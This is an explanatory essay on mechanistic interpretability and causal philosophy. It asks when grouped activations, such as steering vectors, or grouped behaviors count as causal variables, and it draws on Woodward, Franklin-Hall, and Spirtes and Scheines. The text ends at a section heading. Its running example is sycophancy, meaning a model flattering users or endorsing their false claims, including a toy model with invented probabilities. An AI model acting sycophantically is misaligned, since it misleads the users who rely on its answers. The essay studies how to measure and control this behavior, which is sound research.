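# When a Group of Model Activations or Behaviors Counts as a Causal Variable

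## Activations, behaviors and grouped variables

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network computes its output by examining and altering the numbers inside it. A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes many millions of these numbers for a single reply, too many to reason about one at a time. So researchers group them. They find a pattern that runs across thousands of numbers and give it a name, such as "refusal" or "sycophancy" (a tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when they are wrong). They then treat the pattern as one quantity that can go up or down. This assumes the group is a causal variable, meaning that setting it to a value has a definite effect. Only some groups meet that condition, and a group's name doesn't show whether it does.

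Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy in a model. It records the model's internal state during replies that fawn on the user and during replies that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first. The team calls the resulting direction in the space of internal states "sycophancy". When it adds this direction to the internal state in new conversations, the model flatters more. This result doesn't show whether the team has set one variable or changed several things that share a name. Flattering a user and endorsing the user's false belief are different acts, and the direction might drive either one, both, or something vaguer such as general warmth. The team has observed only an increase in flattery, so someone who uses the model to check arithmetic still can't tell whether subtracting the direction would make wrong answers rarer.

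### Layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again. Nearly all current models use a design known as the transformer. For each token, a transformer starts from a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for that token, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the vector h after layer ℓ is

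h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It carries information between layers and does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, so editing the stream at a middle layer can change the model's reply. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, and a stream ten thousand entries wide would have about a million stream values per token, not counting the values inside the layers.

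A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, including the entries of the residual stream and the outputs of single neurons inside an MLP. Activations change with every input, whereas the network's weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Most activations do not have a meaning of their own. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Single entries in the residual stream are even less meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that connect it to the layers, and get a model that behaves exactly as before with every entry changed. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries, so the field's ordinary unit of study is already a grouped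 quantity. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that a direction can represent a concept as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Reading and editing

The opening team's recipe goes by the name difference in means. In symbols, the direction v is the average of h over examples that show the behavior, minus the average of h over examples that do not. To read the quantity on a new input, a researcher takes the dot product h · v, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high reading means that the state lies far along the direction. To edit the quantity, the researcher replaces h with

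h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behavior. A direction that someone uses in this way is a steering vector.

A researcher can also make cruder edits, such as setting a neuron to zero or copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes all of these edits as changes to a causal model. Its running example is a small network of three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input and Y the output. An edit replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. The network is deterministic, so the input and the edit together determine the output scores. Randomness comes from the choice of inputs and, if the software samples the next token, from that sampling.

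Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, both read and edited activations in a production model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed components that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. Separately, they asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The "blissful" reading on an activity correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed the description of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points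 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those whose readings correlated most strongly with preference also tended to shift it most.

### Predicting and setting

Reading and editing agreed in that experiment, but they can disagree. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) gives a small example. Let X₁ be a random quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Y equal X₁ plus noise, and let X₂ equal 10 times Y plus noise, with both noise terms distributed like X₁. The correlation between X₂ and Y is more than 0.99, and anyone who observes that X₂ is 20 should expect Y to be close to 2. But if someone sets X₂ to 20, Y still averages 0, because Y affects X₂ and not the other way around.

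The usual notation distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y | X₂ = 20) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which X₂ happened to be 20, and statisticians call this conditioning. P(Y | do(X₂ = 20)) is the distribution of Y after someone has set X₂ to 20, which means replacing the equation for X₂ with the constant 20 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It presupposes something close to an ideal intervention, a change that sets X₂, cuts it off from its usual causes, and affects Y only through X₂.

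Measuring a language model's activations supports the conditional kind of statement. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from activations, but a probe can be very accurate about information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that don't influence any later layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither finding shows that the model has an internal variable for refusal. On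 their account, a successful steering vector is a means of controlling the model, and it may mix several concepts.

The team in the opening example has gone beyond correlation, since it made an edit and flattery rose. It knows that it set something, but does not yet know what.

### Grouping states and grouping replies

Much of the difficulty for neuroscientists is in intervening on the brain. Weichwald and Peters expect targeted interventions to remain scarce, for physical and ethical reasons. Interpretability researchers with access to a model's internals can set any activation to any value and run the model again, but they still face the other challenge that Weichwald and Peters describe, finding the right variables.

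*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) describes a simulated experiment on 100 neurons. When a picture with a horizontal bar appears, half of the neurons produce a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8. The exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether a pulse occurs, but an instruction to produce a pulse does not specify the firing times, because a great many firing patterns would count as a pulse.

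In this example, the firing of a single neuron is a micro-variable, a variable at the finest level being considered. The presence of a pulse is a macro-variable because its value depends on many micro-variables and several micro-states share each value. A micro-state that gives the macro-variable a particular value is a realizer of that value, so every firing pattern that contains a pulse is a realizer of "pulse present".

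The reading h · v is a macro-variable in the same sense, and an extreme one. In a stream with ten thousand entries, fixing the reading leaves 9,999 dimensions free, and every state that remains possible realizes the same reading. But what counts as micro depends on the level of interest. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their 171 emotion vectors into ten clusters, one of which contains joy, excitement and elation. The reading for "joy" is a macro-variable relative to an entry of the residual stream, but a micro-variable relative to the whole cluster treated as one quantity.

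A behavior is also a group, and its members are outputs. The micro-variables are the tokens of the reply, and the realizers of "sycophantic" are all the replies that a grader would label sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agreement and praise have separate causes. In one of its examples, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model answers that the user is brilliant and that the result is 5. This reply contains both praise and false agreement. A reply that called the user brilliant but gave 6 would contain only the praise, and a bare "5" would contain only the false agreement. A grader with a single label for sycophancy would give all three replies that label.

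Grouping replies and grouping internal states are separate steps, and each needs its own justification. Similar replies can come from different internal states, and one internal state can contribute to many kinds of reply. The difference-in-means method makes this easy to overlook. Researchers sort replies by label, then compute a direction by subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other. In doing so, they extend the label from the replies to the internal states without checking that those states belong together. Obtaining a direction doesn't show that they do, because the subtraction yields one however mixed the groups are.

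### An invented model with two features

A toy example, invented along with its numbers, shows the difficulty in a case simple enough to compute. A user asserts something false and asks a model about it. The model has two features, each either off (0) or on (1). Feature a promotes echoing the user's false claim, and feature p promotes flattering the user. The model answers wrongly with probability 0.1 when a is off and 0.8 when a is on, regardless of p.

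A team unaware of this arrangement measures sycophancy with a single score, S = a + p. The method in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) similarly scores sycophancy as the sum of specific feature activations. The toy model has four possible internal states.

| a (echo the false claim) | p (flatter the user) | Score S | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
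| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |

The features a and p are the micro-variables and S is the macro-variable. The values S = 0 and S = 2 each have one realizer, and S = 1 has two.

S is a fairly good predictor. Suppose the two realizers of S = 1 occur equally often in the conversations the team records. The model then answers wrongly in 45 percent of the conversations where S = 1, and the team can expect about the same rate in further conversations of the same kind.

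Now the team starts with both features off and sets S to 1, which it can do by switching on either p or a. If it switches on p, the model flatters more, as it did for the team with the steering vector, and the chance of a wrong answer stays at 0.1. If it switches on a, that chance rises to 0.8. P(wrong answer | do(S = 1)) therefore has no single value, because setting S to 1 doesn't determine which feature is switched on.

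## What interventionism asks of a causal variable

Interventionism is the philosophical theory that deals most directly with setting variables. James Woodward published its best-known version in 2003. On this theory, X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y in at least some background circumstances. The intervention need not be feasible, and X can be anything that takes at least two values.

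By this standard, the sycophancy score S in the toy model is a cause of wrong answers, since raising S from 0 to 2 makes them more common, even though setting S to 1 has no definite effect on them. X is a cause if at least one intervention on it is effective, but a claim about what would happen if someone set X to a value must hold for every way of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this stricter requirement with a variable Y that equals 3 only when X is 1.5. Even if X is in fact 1.5, it is false that Y would be 3 if someone set X between 1 and 3, because that range, like S = 1, has more than one realizer, and most of them give Y a different value.

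So we claim very little about a grouped variable when we say only that it is a "cause". To use the variable as a control, we need the stricter claim.

### Conditions on an ideal intervention

Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the readings predict storms without causing them. Moving the dial by hand ought to reveal this, but whether it does depends on how the person moves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Woodward's conditions in which an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y meets four requirements, and an experiment can fail any of them.

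1. The intervention alone determines X. Someone who nudges the needle but leaves the mechanism connected fails here, since the pressure still helps to set the reading and the reading still predicts storms.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug can speed their recovery by raising their hopes, even when the drug itself does nothing.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the dial to match it will find that storms still follow low readings.
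4. The other causes of Y keep their values, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y. If the treated ward gets better nurses in the week the drug arrives, patients may recover faster with no help from the drug.

An intervention on X is "fat-handed" if it also changes other causes of Y. For example, giving patients a pill can change their expectations as well as the amount of drug in their bodies, and both can affect recovery. A steering vector may also be fat-handed, if it shifts several traits that all influence the reply. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the outcome being studied. Giving patients the pill is still a good way to study how much of the drug reaches the blood, because their expectations don't affect that.

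### Variables built from other variables

These conditions cause problems when a macro-variable and its micro-variables appear in the same causal diagram. To set S to 2, the team must switch on a, the feature that makes the toy model echo false claims. But a affects the answer, so if the diagram shows S and a as separate variables, the intervention reaches the outcome through a and bypasses S, which breaks the second condition. It also breaks the fourth, because a is another cause of the outcome and its value has changed. The team can't avoid this, because S is the sum of a and p and can't change while both are held fixed.

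Taken literally, the conditions permit no ideal intervention on any macro-variable whose realizers are also in the diagram. Neither the pulse among the 100 simulated neurons nor the temperature of a gas would cause anything. Dong (2022) points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the original definition assumed no variable in the model stood in a logical or ontological relation to another. Woodward amended the definition in 2015 so that a route through X's own realizer no longer counts as bypassing X.

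The amendment is sensible, since the only way to change a macro-variable is to change its realizer, but it doesn't make the effect of S determinate. Under the amended conditions, switching on p and switching on a are both ideal ways to raise S from 0 to 1. Neither edit directly changes anything outside S, but they have different effects on the answer. Ambiguity is therefore a separate fault from fat-handedness. An edit that switches on p and also damages the model's arithmetic is fat-handed, because arithmetic is not part of S. If the edit only switches on p, it isn't fat-handed, but the team still can't tell from it what another way of setting S to 1 would do.

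To apply the amendment, we also need to know what the variable consists of. Unlike S, the word "sycophancy" has no formula, so if an edit makes replies both more flattering and warmer, it is unclear whether the extra warmth is part of the change in sycophancy or a side effect.

### Criteria for choosing variables

Woodward took up the choice of variables directly in a 2016 paper. The approach there is to name a goal of inquiry and then justify criteria by showing that they help to reach it, with causal explanation as the goal. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists the seven criteria that result. In paraphrase, researchers should look for variables such that:

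- there is a clear answer about what would happen if someone manipulated them;
- manipulating them has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
- someone could, in principle, set each one whatever values the others have;
- they satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means roughly that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects carry further information about it;
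- the causal relationships among them come as close as possible to deterministic ones;
- those relationships stay stable when background conditions change;
- the resulting graph represents the causal dependencies accurately.

S does badly on this list. Its effect on wrong answers is ambiguous, and it can't be set independently of a and p. Its effect is also unstable, since the error rate at S = 1 was 45 percent only because the two realizers were equally common. If flattery alone accounted for 80 percent of those conversations, the rate would drop to 24 percent without any change inside the model. The features a and p have none of these problems. Either can be set without the other, and neither one's effect on wrong answers depends on the mix of conversations.

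Rice accepts these criteria for causal modeling but thinks they leave out much of what guides scientists, who also have other aims and must work with the measurements and techniques available to them. Rice calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability". Interpretability researchers face it too. A difference-in-means direction is easy to compute from labeled replies, which is a good reason to try it but not evidence that it meets Woodward's criteria.

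A separate literature covers the requirement that interventions be well-defined, which Dong distinguishes from the requirement that they be ideal. The definition of an ideal intervention takes the variables as given, so it can't be used to check whether they were a good choice. Dong proposes that an intervention is well-defined if it meets two conditions. First, the effect of X on Y must be sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions that one can at least conceive of. Second, the intervention actually available, which may be far from ideal, must let researchers identify that effect reasonably unambiguously with the resources they have. Conceiving of an intervention can be enough for the first condition. For example, nobody can double the distance to the moon, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to work out how doing so would affect the tides.

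Dong stresses that a variable has this status only relative to a particular effect. Manipulating total cholesterol may have an ambiguous effect on heart disease but an unambiguous effect on some other outcome. Whether sycophancy is a causal variable likewise depends on the outcome in question. Suppose that each active feature adds one sentence to the toy model's reply. Setting S to 1 then adds exactly one sentence, whichever feature is on, so S is a good causal variable for the reply's length but a bad one for its accuracy.

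### Proportionality and the right amount of detail

A pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red is shown a scarlet target, and it pecks. Both "the target was scarlet" and "the target was red" name causes of the peck, but most people find the second a better explanation, because any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Woodward accounts for this with a principle called proportionality, which goes back to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Under this principle, different values of the cause should go with different values of the effect, and the cause should include every distinction that matters to the effect and no others.

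In the toy model, the feature a has the right level of detail as a cause of wrong answers. The pair (a, p) is too detailed, since flipping p doesn't affect whether the answer is wrong, and S isn't detailed enough, since S = 1 covers two states with different effects. For the length of the reply, S has the right level of detail, because p also affects length and a alone omits it.

Defenders of high-level sciences such as psychology and economics have hoped that proportionality would give them a reason to prefer their variables to physical ones. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that it doesn't. The two pigeon explanations are incomplete until someone specifies the alternative to "scarlet" or "red". If the alternative to scarlet is "not scarlet", the low-level explanation fails, because the pigeon would also have pecked at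 crimson. But if the cause takes just two values, scarlet and cyan, then changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. Each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, so the variable is proportional. Red versus non-red is proportional too, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either variable. Franklin-Hall's method works for any event that interventionists can explain, by pairing the exact state that came before the event with any exact state that would have prevented it.

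The same problem can arise outside the pigeon example. Suppose the team compares only S = 0 with S = 2 and finds a different error rate for each. S will look perfectly proportional to wrong answers until someone tests S = 1. A study that compares heavily sycophantic replies with neutral ones can lead to the same mistake.

Requiring the values of the cause to cover every way in which the effect could come about or fail to is an obvious repair, but it would call for explanations that no scientist gives. Under this requirement, red versus non-red is a better variable than scarlet versus cyan. But the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so an even better variable would be "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" versus "none of these". By the same reasoning, an ecologist could no longer explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a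 rise in the number of foxes, and would have to cite a single factor that combines foxes, floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes.

Franklin-Hall then considers adding a preference for stability, because a lumped cause depends on more background conditions than any one of its parts. A red target, unlike food, needs light to make the pigeon peck, so a cause that includes both depends on the conditions for both. This fails as well, because one can write the background conditions into the variable, giving it one value for all the total circumstances in which the pigeon would peck and another for all the rest. That variable satisfies every requirement so far but explains almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked.

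Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists are too permissive about what counts as a variable and sketches two ways to be stricter. One is to admit only properties that are "natural" in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, though Woodward has tried to keep such metaphysics out of interventionism. The other is to appeal to human interests, for example by preferring variables that people can already manipulate. *The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* argues that variables defined using "or" also cause problems for Woodward's definition of an intervention, and seeks a solution in a theory of causal powers.

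Woodward has a fair reply to much of this. The complaint about scarlet versus cyan was that it leaves out something true and useful, that any shade of red would have worked. If inquiry starts from a goal, as the 2016 paper argues, the goal also limits the alternatives. Someone who studies how pigeons respond to colors is considering a range of colors, not electrodes in the cerebellum. Once that range is fixed, the pigeon's behavior makes red versus non-red a better variable than either the narrower or the wider one. Franklin-Hall anticipates this reply and answers that the range is hard to restrict in a principled way. That seems right for a general theory of explanation. It is less damaging for an experimenter, who has to choose a set of prompts and a set of edits anyway and can report them. But if Franklin-Hall is right, the experimenter can't treat a good fit between cause and effect as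 a sign that the variable is at the correct level, because the fit may come from the choice of contrast.

The objection also concerns which explanation is better. It leaves untouched the claim that red and scarlet are both causes.

### Which actions count as interventions

So far we have assumed that people can tell when they have intervened on X and nothing else. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how much depends on this assumption. They begin with a conversation between two invented researchers.

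Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both are normally distributed with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He knows that they have no hidden common cause but can't tell which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and she proposes a test. If Omar sets B to 5, A should keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. The prediction could fail, because if B caused A, setting B to 5 would shift A to a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5.

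After Omar's first attempt, A has mean 2 and variance 4, B has mean 0 and variance 7, and their covariance is 3. Sofia objects that B is not fixed at 5. Omar tries something else, and now B is always 5 and A is always 1. This isn't what Sofia predicted either, but she says Omar must have intervened on A as well and tells him to change only B. On the third attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1, and Sofia declares that she was right.

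She may be right, but the experiment didn't show it. Her final instructions were to fix B at 5 without changing the distribution of A, and any action that follows them produces the predicted result, whichever way the causation runs. A colleague who believed that B causes A could have done the same, dismissing the third attempt as tampering with A and making Omar try again until A had a mean of 2.5.

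Jørgensen and colleagues separate actions in the world from interventions in a model. An action is whatever someone does, and it produces some distribution of the measured quantities. An intervention is an operation on the model's equations or probabilities. An interpretation specifies which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under an interpretation if, whenever an action counts as an intervention, it produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Sofia's interpretation copies the model's own definition of an intervention. Under it, an action counts as intervening on B if it changes how B depends on its causes in the intended way, leaves every other such dependence unchanged, and adds no new ones. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets this standard exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. Every model that fits the observational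 data is therefore valid under Sofia's interpretation, and no experiment can refute it.

One might hope to escape by writing down sensible requirements for an interpretation and looking for one that meets them all. The paper's main theorem blocks this route. It concerns four requirements:

- if an action produces exactly the distribution that the model gives for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention;
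- an action does not count as two interventions for which the model gives different distributions;
- whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration;
- an action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention at all.

Any interpretation that meets all four requirements is Sofia's, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. The action can't have created forbidden dependencies, so the model contains some intervention b, perhaps a complicated one on every variable, that reproduces the observed distribution exactly. Considering b alongside d doesn't change whether the action counts as d. The action also counts as b, because it matches b, and it can't count as both unless the model gives the same distribution for each. So the model's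 distribution for d must match the observed one, whatever that is. A fifth requirement, that the action set its target variables in the way the intervention specifies, then holds automatically.

To get a model that experiments can refute, one has to give up at least one of these requirements. One option is to recognize only perfect interventions, which cut their targets off entirely from their usual causes. This gives up the rule that a match is enough. Under it, Omar's first attempt counts as an intervention on A alone, because A's distribution changed while B still depended on A. Sofia's model then implies a mean of 2 and a variance of 5 for B. Omar found 0 and 7, so the model fails. (Jørgensen and colleagues use the same interpretation to refute a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease.)

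Another option is to count an action as an intervention on any single variable that it sets to the specified value, even if it also changes others. One action can then count as several interventions, for which a model makes different predictions. Omar's second attempt counts as setting B to 5, and since A was stuck at 1, Sofia's model fails again. Under both options, a clumsy action can make a correct model fail, and allowing more actions means that fewer models pass.

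A third interpretation admits only the simplest action that would set the variable. Suppose someone wants to know how a week of smoking affects the heart, and the participants in a study take up hard exercise to compensate. Smoking plus exercise isn't the simplest way to smoke, so their results don't count. But "simplest" is hard to define. In one of the paper's examples, a figure can stand at any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Of the left-hand positions, the middle one gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1. When the figure picks positions at random, it gets +1 two times in three when it goes left, and a model in which side causes reward predicts the same for setting the side to left. The prediction holds if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, a random choice among the three positions. It fails if the simplest way is the one with the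 fewest steps, because the figure then always goes to the middle position and gets −1. "Left" is a macro-value that any of three positions can realize, so whether the model's prediction about it is true depends on a convention for choosing among them.

Woodward's conditions partly address the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them from Pearl's definition, on which an intervention must leave every other mechanism undisturbed, apparently including any that runs from X to Y. That invites circularity if the aim is to find out whether X causes Y. Woodward's four conditions refer only to other causal facts, such as whether the intervention affects Y by a separate route, and researchers can often check these without already knowing whether X causes Y. The conditions don't refute the theorem, but they offer a way to decide what counts as an intervention on grounds other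 than the result. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute much of the success of ordinary science to restrictions of this kind, which protocols and background knowledge enforce implicitly.

They doubt that the study of language models has such restrictions. Developers might try to make a model more honest by training it on human ratings or by training it to follow a written set of principles, and researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are two ways of performing one intervention. Edits to activations are easier to describe because researchers know exactly which numbers they changed, but they still have to decide whether changing those numbers counts as setting the variable they named.

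The team with the toy model faces this decision when it switches on p and finds that wrong answers are no more common than before. It could conclude that raising sycophancy doesn't always make the model less accurate. Or, like Sofia, it could say that it had raised only flattery, which wasn't really sycophancy, and keep trying edits until one produced wrong answers. The team can rule out this second response by writing down, before looking at any answers, that switching on p counts as setting S to 1.

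## Ambiguous manipulation of aggregates

The problem with setting S to 1 in the toy model can arise whenever researchers define a variable as a sum, an average or some other function of quantities with different effects. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines trace it to the standard assumption in theories of causal inference that, when an ideal manipulation sets exactly one variable to a value, the method used to set it doesn't matter. For a defined variable, the method often does matter. A manipulation is ambiguous if the chosen value doesn't determine which realizer will result and the possible realizers have different effects.

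### Two kinds of cholesterol

Their example is a simplified version of a real medical case. Researchers notice that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol includes both LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments on the diets give conflicting results.

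Spirtes and Scheines let each kind of cholesterol be either low or high. HDL is high with probability 0.2 and LDL with probability 0.4, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are. Each kind also causes its own disease, Disease 1 for HDL and Disease 2 for LDL. The last three columns give the probability of each disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
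|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A person's total cholesterol can be set to medium by making only HDL high or only LDL high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The population rate is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could cut the risk by nearly four-fifths or raise it by about two-thirds.

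Spirtes and Scheines accept several ways of reporting the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. One can give both values, average them using prior probabilities on the realizers, or say that one can't tell. They object to giving only one value, such as 0.1, without saying that another way of setting total cholesterol to medium might give 0.8.

### What a randomized trial would miss

A randomized trial gives the kind of answer they object to. Suppose a company recruits patients who are high in both LDL and HDL cholesterol, so that their risk is 0.3, and gives a randomly chosen half of them a drug that lowers their total cholesterol to medium. If the drug lowers LDL, the risk in the treated group falls to 0.1. A rival company tests a drug that lowers HDL instead, and the risk in its treated group rises to 0.8. Both companies can report that they measured the effect of lowering total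 cholesterol from high to medium.

Neither has made a statistical mistake. Randomization balances the other causes of heart disease between the treated and untreated groups, so the difference in outcomes is due to the drug. But every treated patient in a trial gets the same drug, so the realizer never varies and the trial's data can't show that it matters. Recruiting more patients only makes the estimate for that one drug more precise.

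Mixing the realizers within one trial wouldn't necessarily help. If a diet left half the patients with only HDL high and half with only LDL high, 45 percent of them would get heart disease. Anyone who recorded only total cholesterol and heart disease couldn't distinguish this from a trial in which every patient had a risk of 0.45.

### Determinate effects

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the heart disease column. The probability is now 0.1 when both kinds are low, 0.3 when only one is high, and 0.8 when both are high. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives 0.3 whichever kind is high, so its effect on heart disease is determinate.

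The effects of total cholesterol on the other two illnesses are ambiguous because they depend on whether HDL or LDL is high. Making only HDL high still gives a 0.9 chance of Disease 1, while making only LDL high still gives 0.2. For Disease 2, the chances are 0.3 and 0.8. As with the sycophancy score S, whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable depends on the outcome.

Someone who has never heard of HDL and LDL could also tell the two examples apart. Once we know a person's total cholesterol, learning whether they have Disease 1 helps a great deal in predicting heart disease in the first example, but doesn't help in the second. By the numbers above, among people with medium total cholesterol in the first example, 36 percent of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, against 77 percent of those without it, because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL. That gap would give a researcher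 reason to suspect that "medium" covers more than one state, but it wouldn't prove it, since Disease 1 might protect the heart in some other way.

Determinate effects are a special case, though. Methods that infer causes from observational data usually assume faithfulness, the principle that independences in the data result from the structure of the causal graph and not from coincidental probabilities. In the second example, total cholesterol makes HDL and LDL irrelevant to heart disease only because two probabilities both equal 0.3. Faithfulness rules out such a match, so Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken the principle to allow for determinate effects. If the effects of the components were unrelated, we would rarely expect them to be equal. When they are equal, there is usually a mechanism that responds only to the total, as an elevator's overload alarm responds to the combined weight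 of the passengers.

### Inferences that survive

Spirtes and Scheines then ask what someone could reliably infer from observational data on total cholesterol and the three illnesses, without measuring HDL or LDL and without ruling out hidden common causes. They compare what that person could infer with and without assuming that all manipulations are unambiguous.

| Effect of setting | Example 1, assuming no ambiguity | Example 1, allowing ambiguity | Example 2, assuming no ambiguity | Example 2, allowing ambiguity |
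|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 on Disease 2, or the reverse | none | none | none | none |
| Disease 1 or 2 on heart disease or total cholesterol | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol on Disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol on heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | equals the observed rate | equals the observed rate |
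| Heart disease on Disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | none |
| Heart disease on total cholesterol | can't tell | can't tell | none | none |

Several rows cover more than one pair of variables. If we count pairs rather than rows, allowing for ambiguity reduces the number of definite answers from six to two in the first example and from eight to six in the second.

Some of the lost answers were wrong, including the one about the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1. In the data, Diseases 1 and 2 are each correlated with total cholesterol but not with each other. If total cholesterol caused Disease 1, the two diseases would be correlated, because total cholesterol is correlated with Disease 2. They aren't, so by the standard reasoning total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. Yet someone who raises total cholesterol by raising HDL raises the chance of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9.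 The reasoning fails because it assumes that one can set total cholesterol without changing HDL or LDL.

In the second example, the effect on heart disease is determinate, so one can still infer it from the observed rates while allowing for ambiguity. In both examples, the existing algorithms remain reliable if one reinterprets their output using a few simple rules. This approach fails in other cases, such as when Diseases 1 and 2 are correlated through a third measured variable. Spirtes and Scheines leave open whether any practical method is both correct and informative in general.

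### Sources of ambiguity

Total cholesterol is ambiguous because it mixes components. Dong describes other sources of ambiguity too, and each calls for a different response.

When the ambiguity comes from the components, the solution is to replace total cholesterol in the model with HDL and LDL. Adjusting for confounders, the usual remedy for a misleading correlation, doesn't help because the ambiguity can arise without a confounder. Holding HDL fixed while changing the total doesn't make the intervention on the total precise either, because that is an intervention on LDL.

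A variable can also have different effects in different contexts. Ecologists have observed that more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats may differ in how their species interact, and so in their stability. Adding species to a habitat may therefore fail to make it more stable. Researchers can still use diversity as a variable if they compare habitats with similar interactions. Dong thinks almost every high-level variable depends on context to some extent, but that many remain useful in ordinary conditions.

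The hardest cases involve contested concepts. Changing a person's race might mean changing some genes, or their upbringing or ancestry as well, depending on what one thinks race is, and we can't settle which by measurement. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagines a society with two racial groups that are alike in every other respect that could affect wages. If one group still earns less, he argues, race must be the cause. Dong replies that race in the imagined society is no longer what we were asking about, because racial groups in our society differ in many ways, and those differences are part of what makes race hard to define. Similarly, a team that defines sycophancy as the score S gets a precise variable, but its findings may no longer be about what people mean by sycophancy.

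Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases than fine ones, which may justify some ambiguity. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose of the study. Dong doesn't conclude that researchers should always use the finest variables available.

### The dispute over consistency

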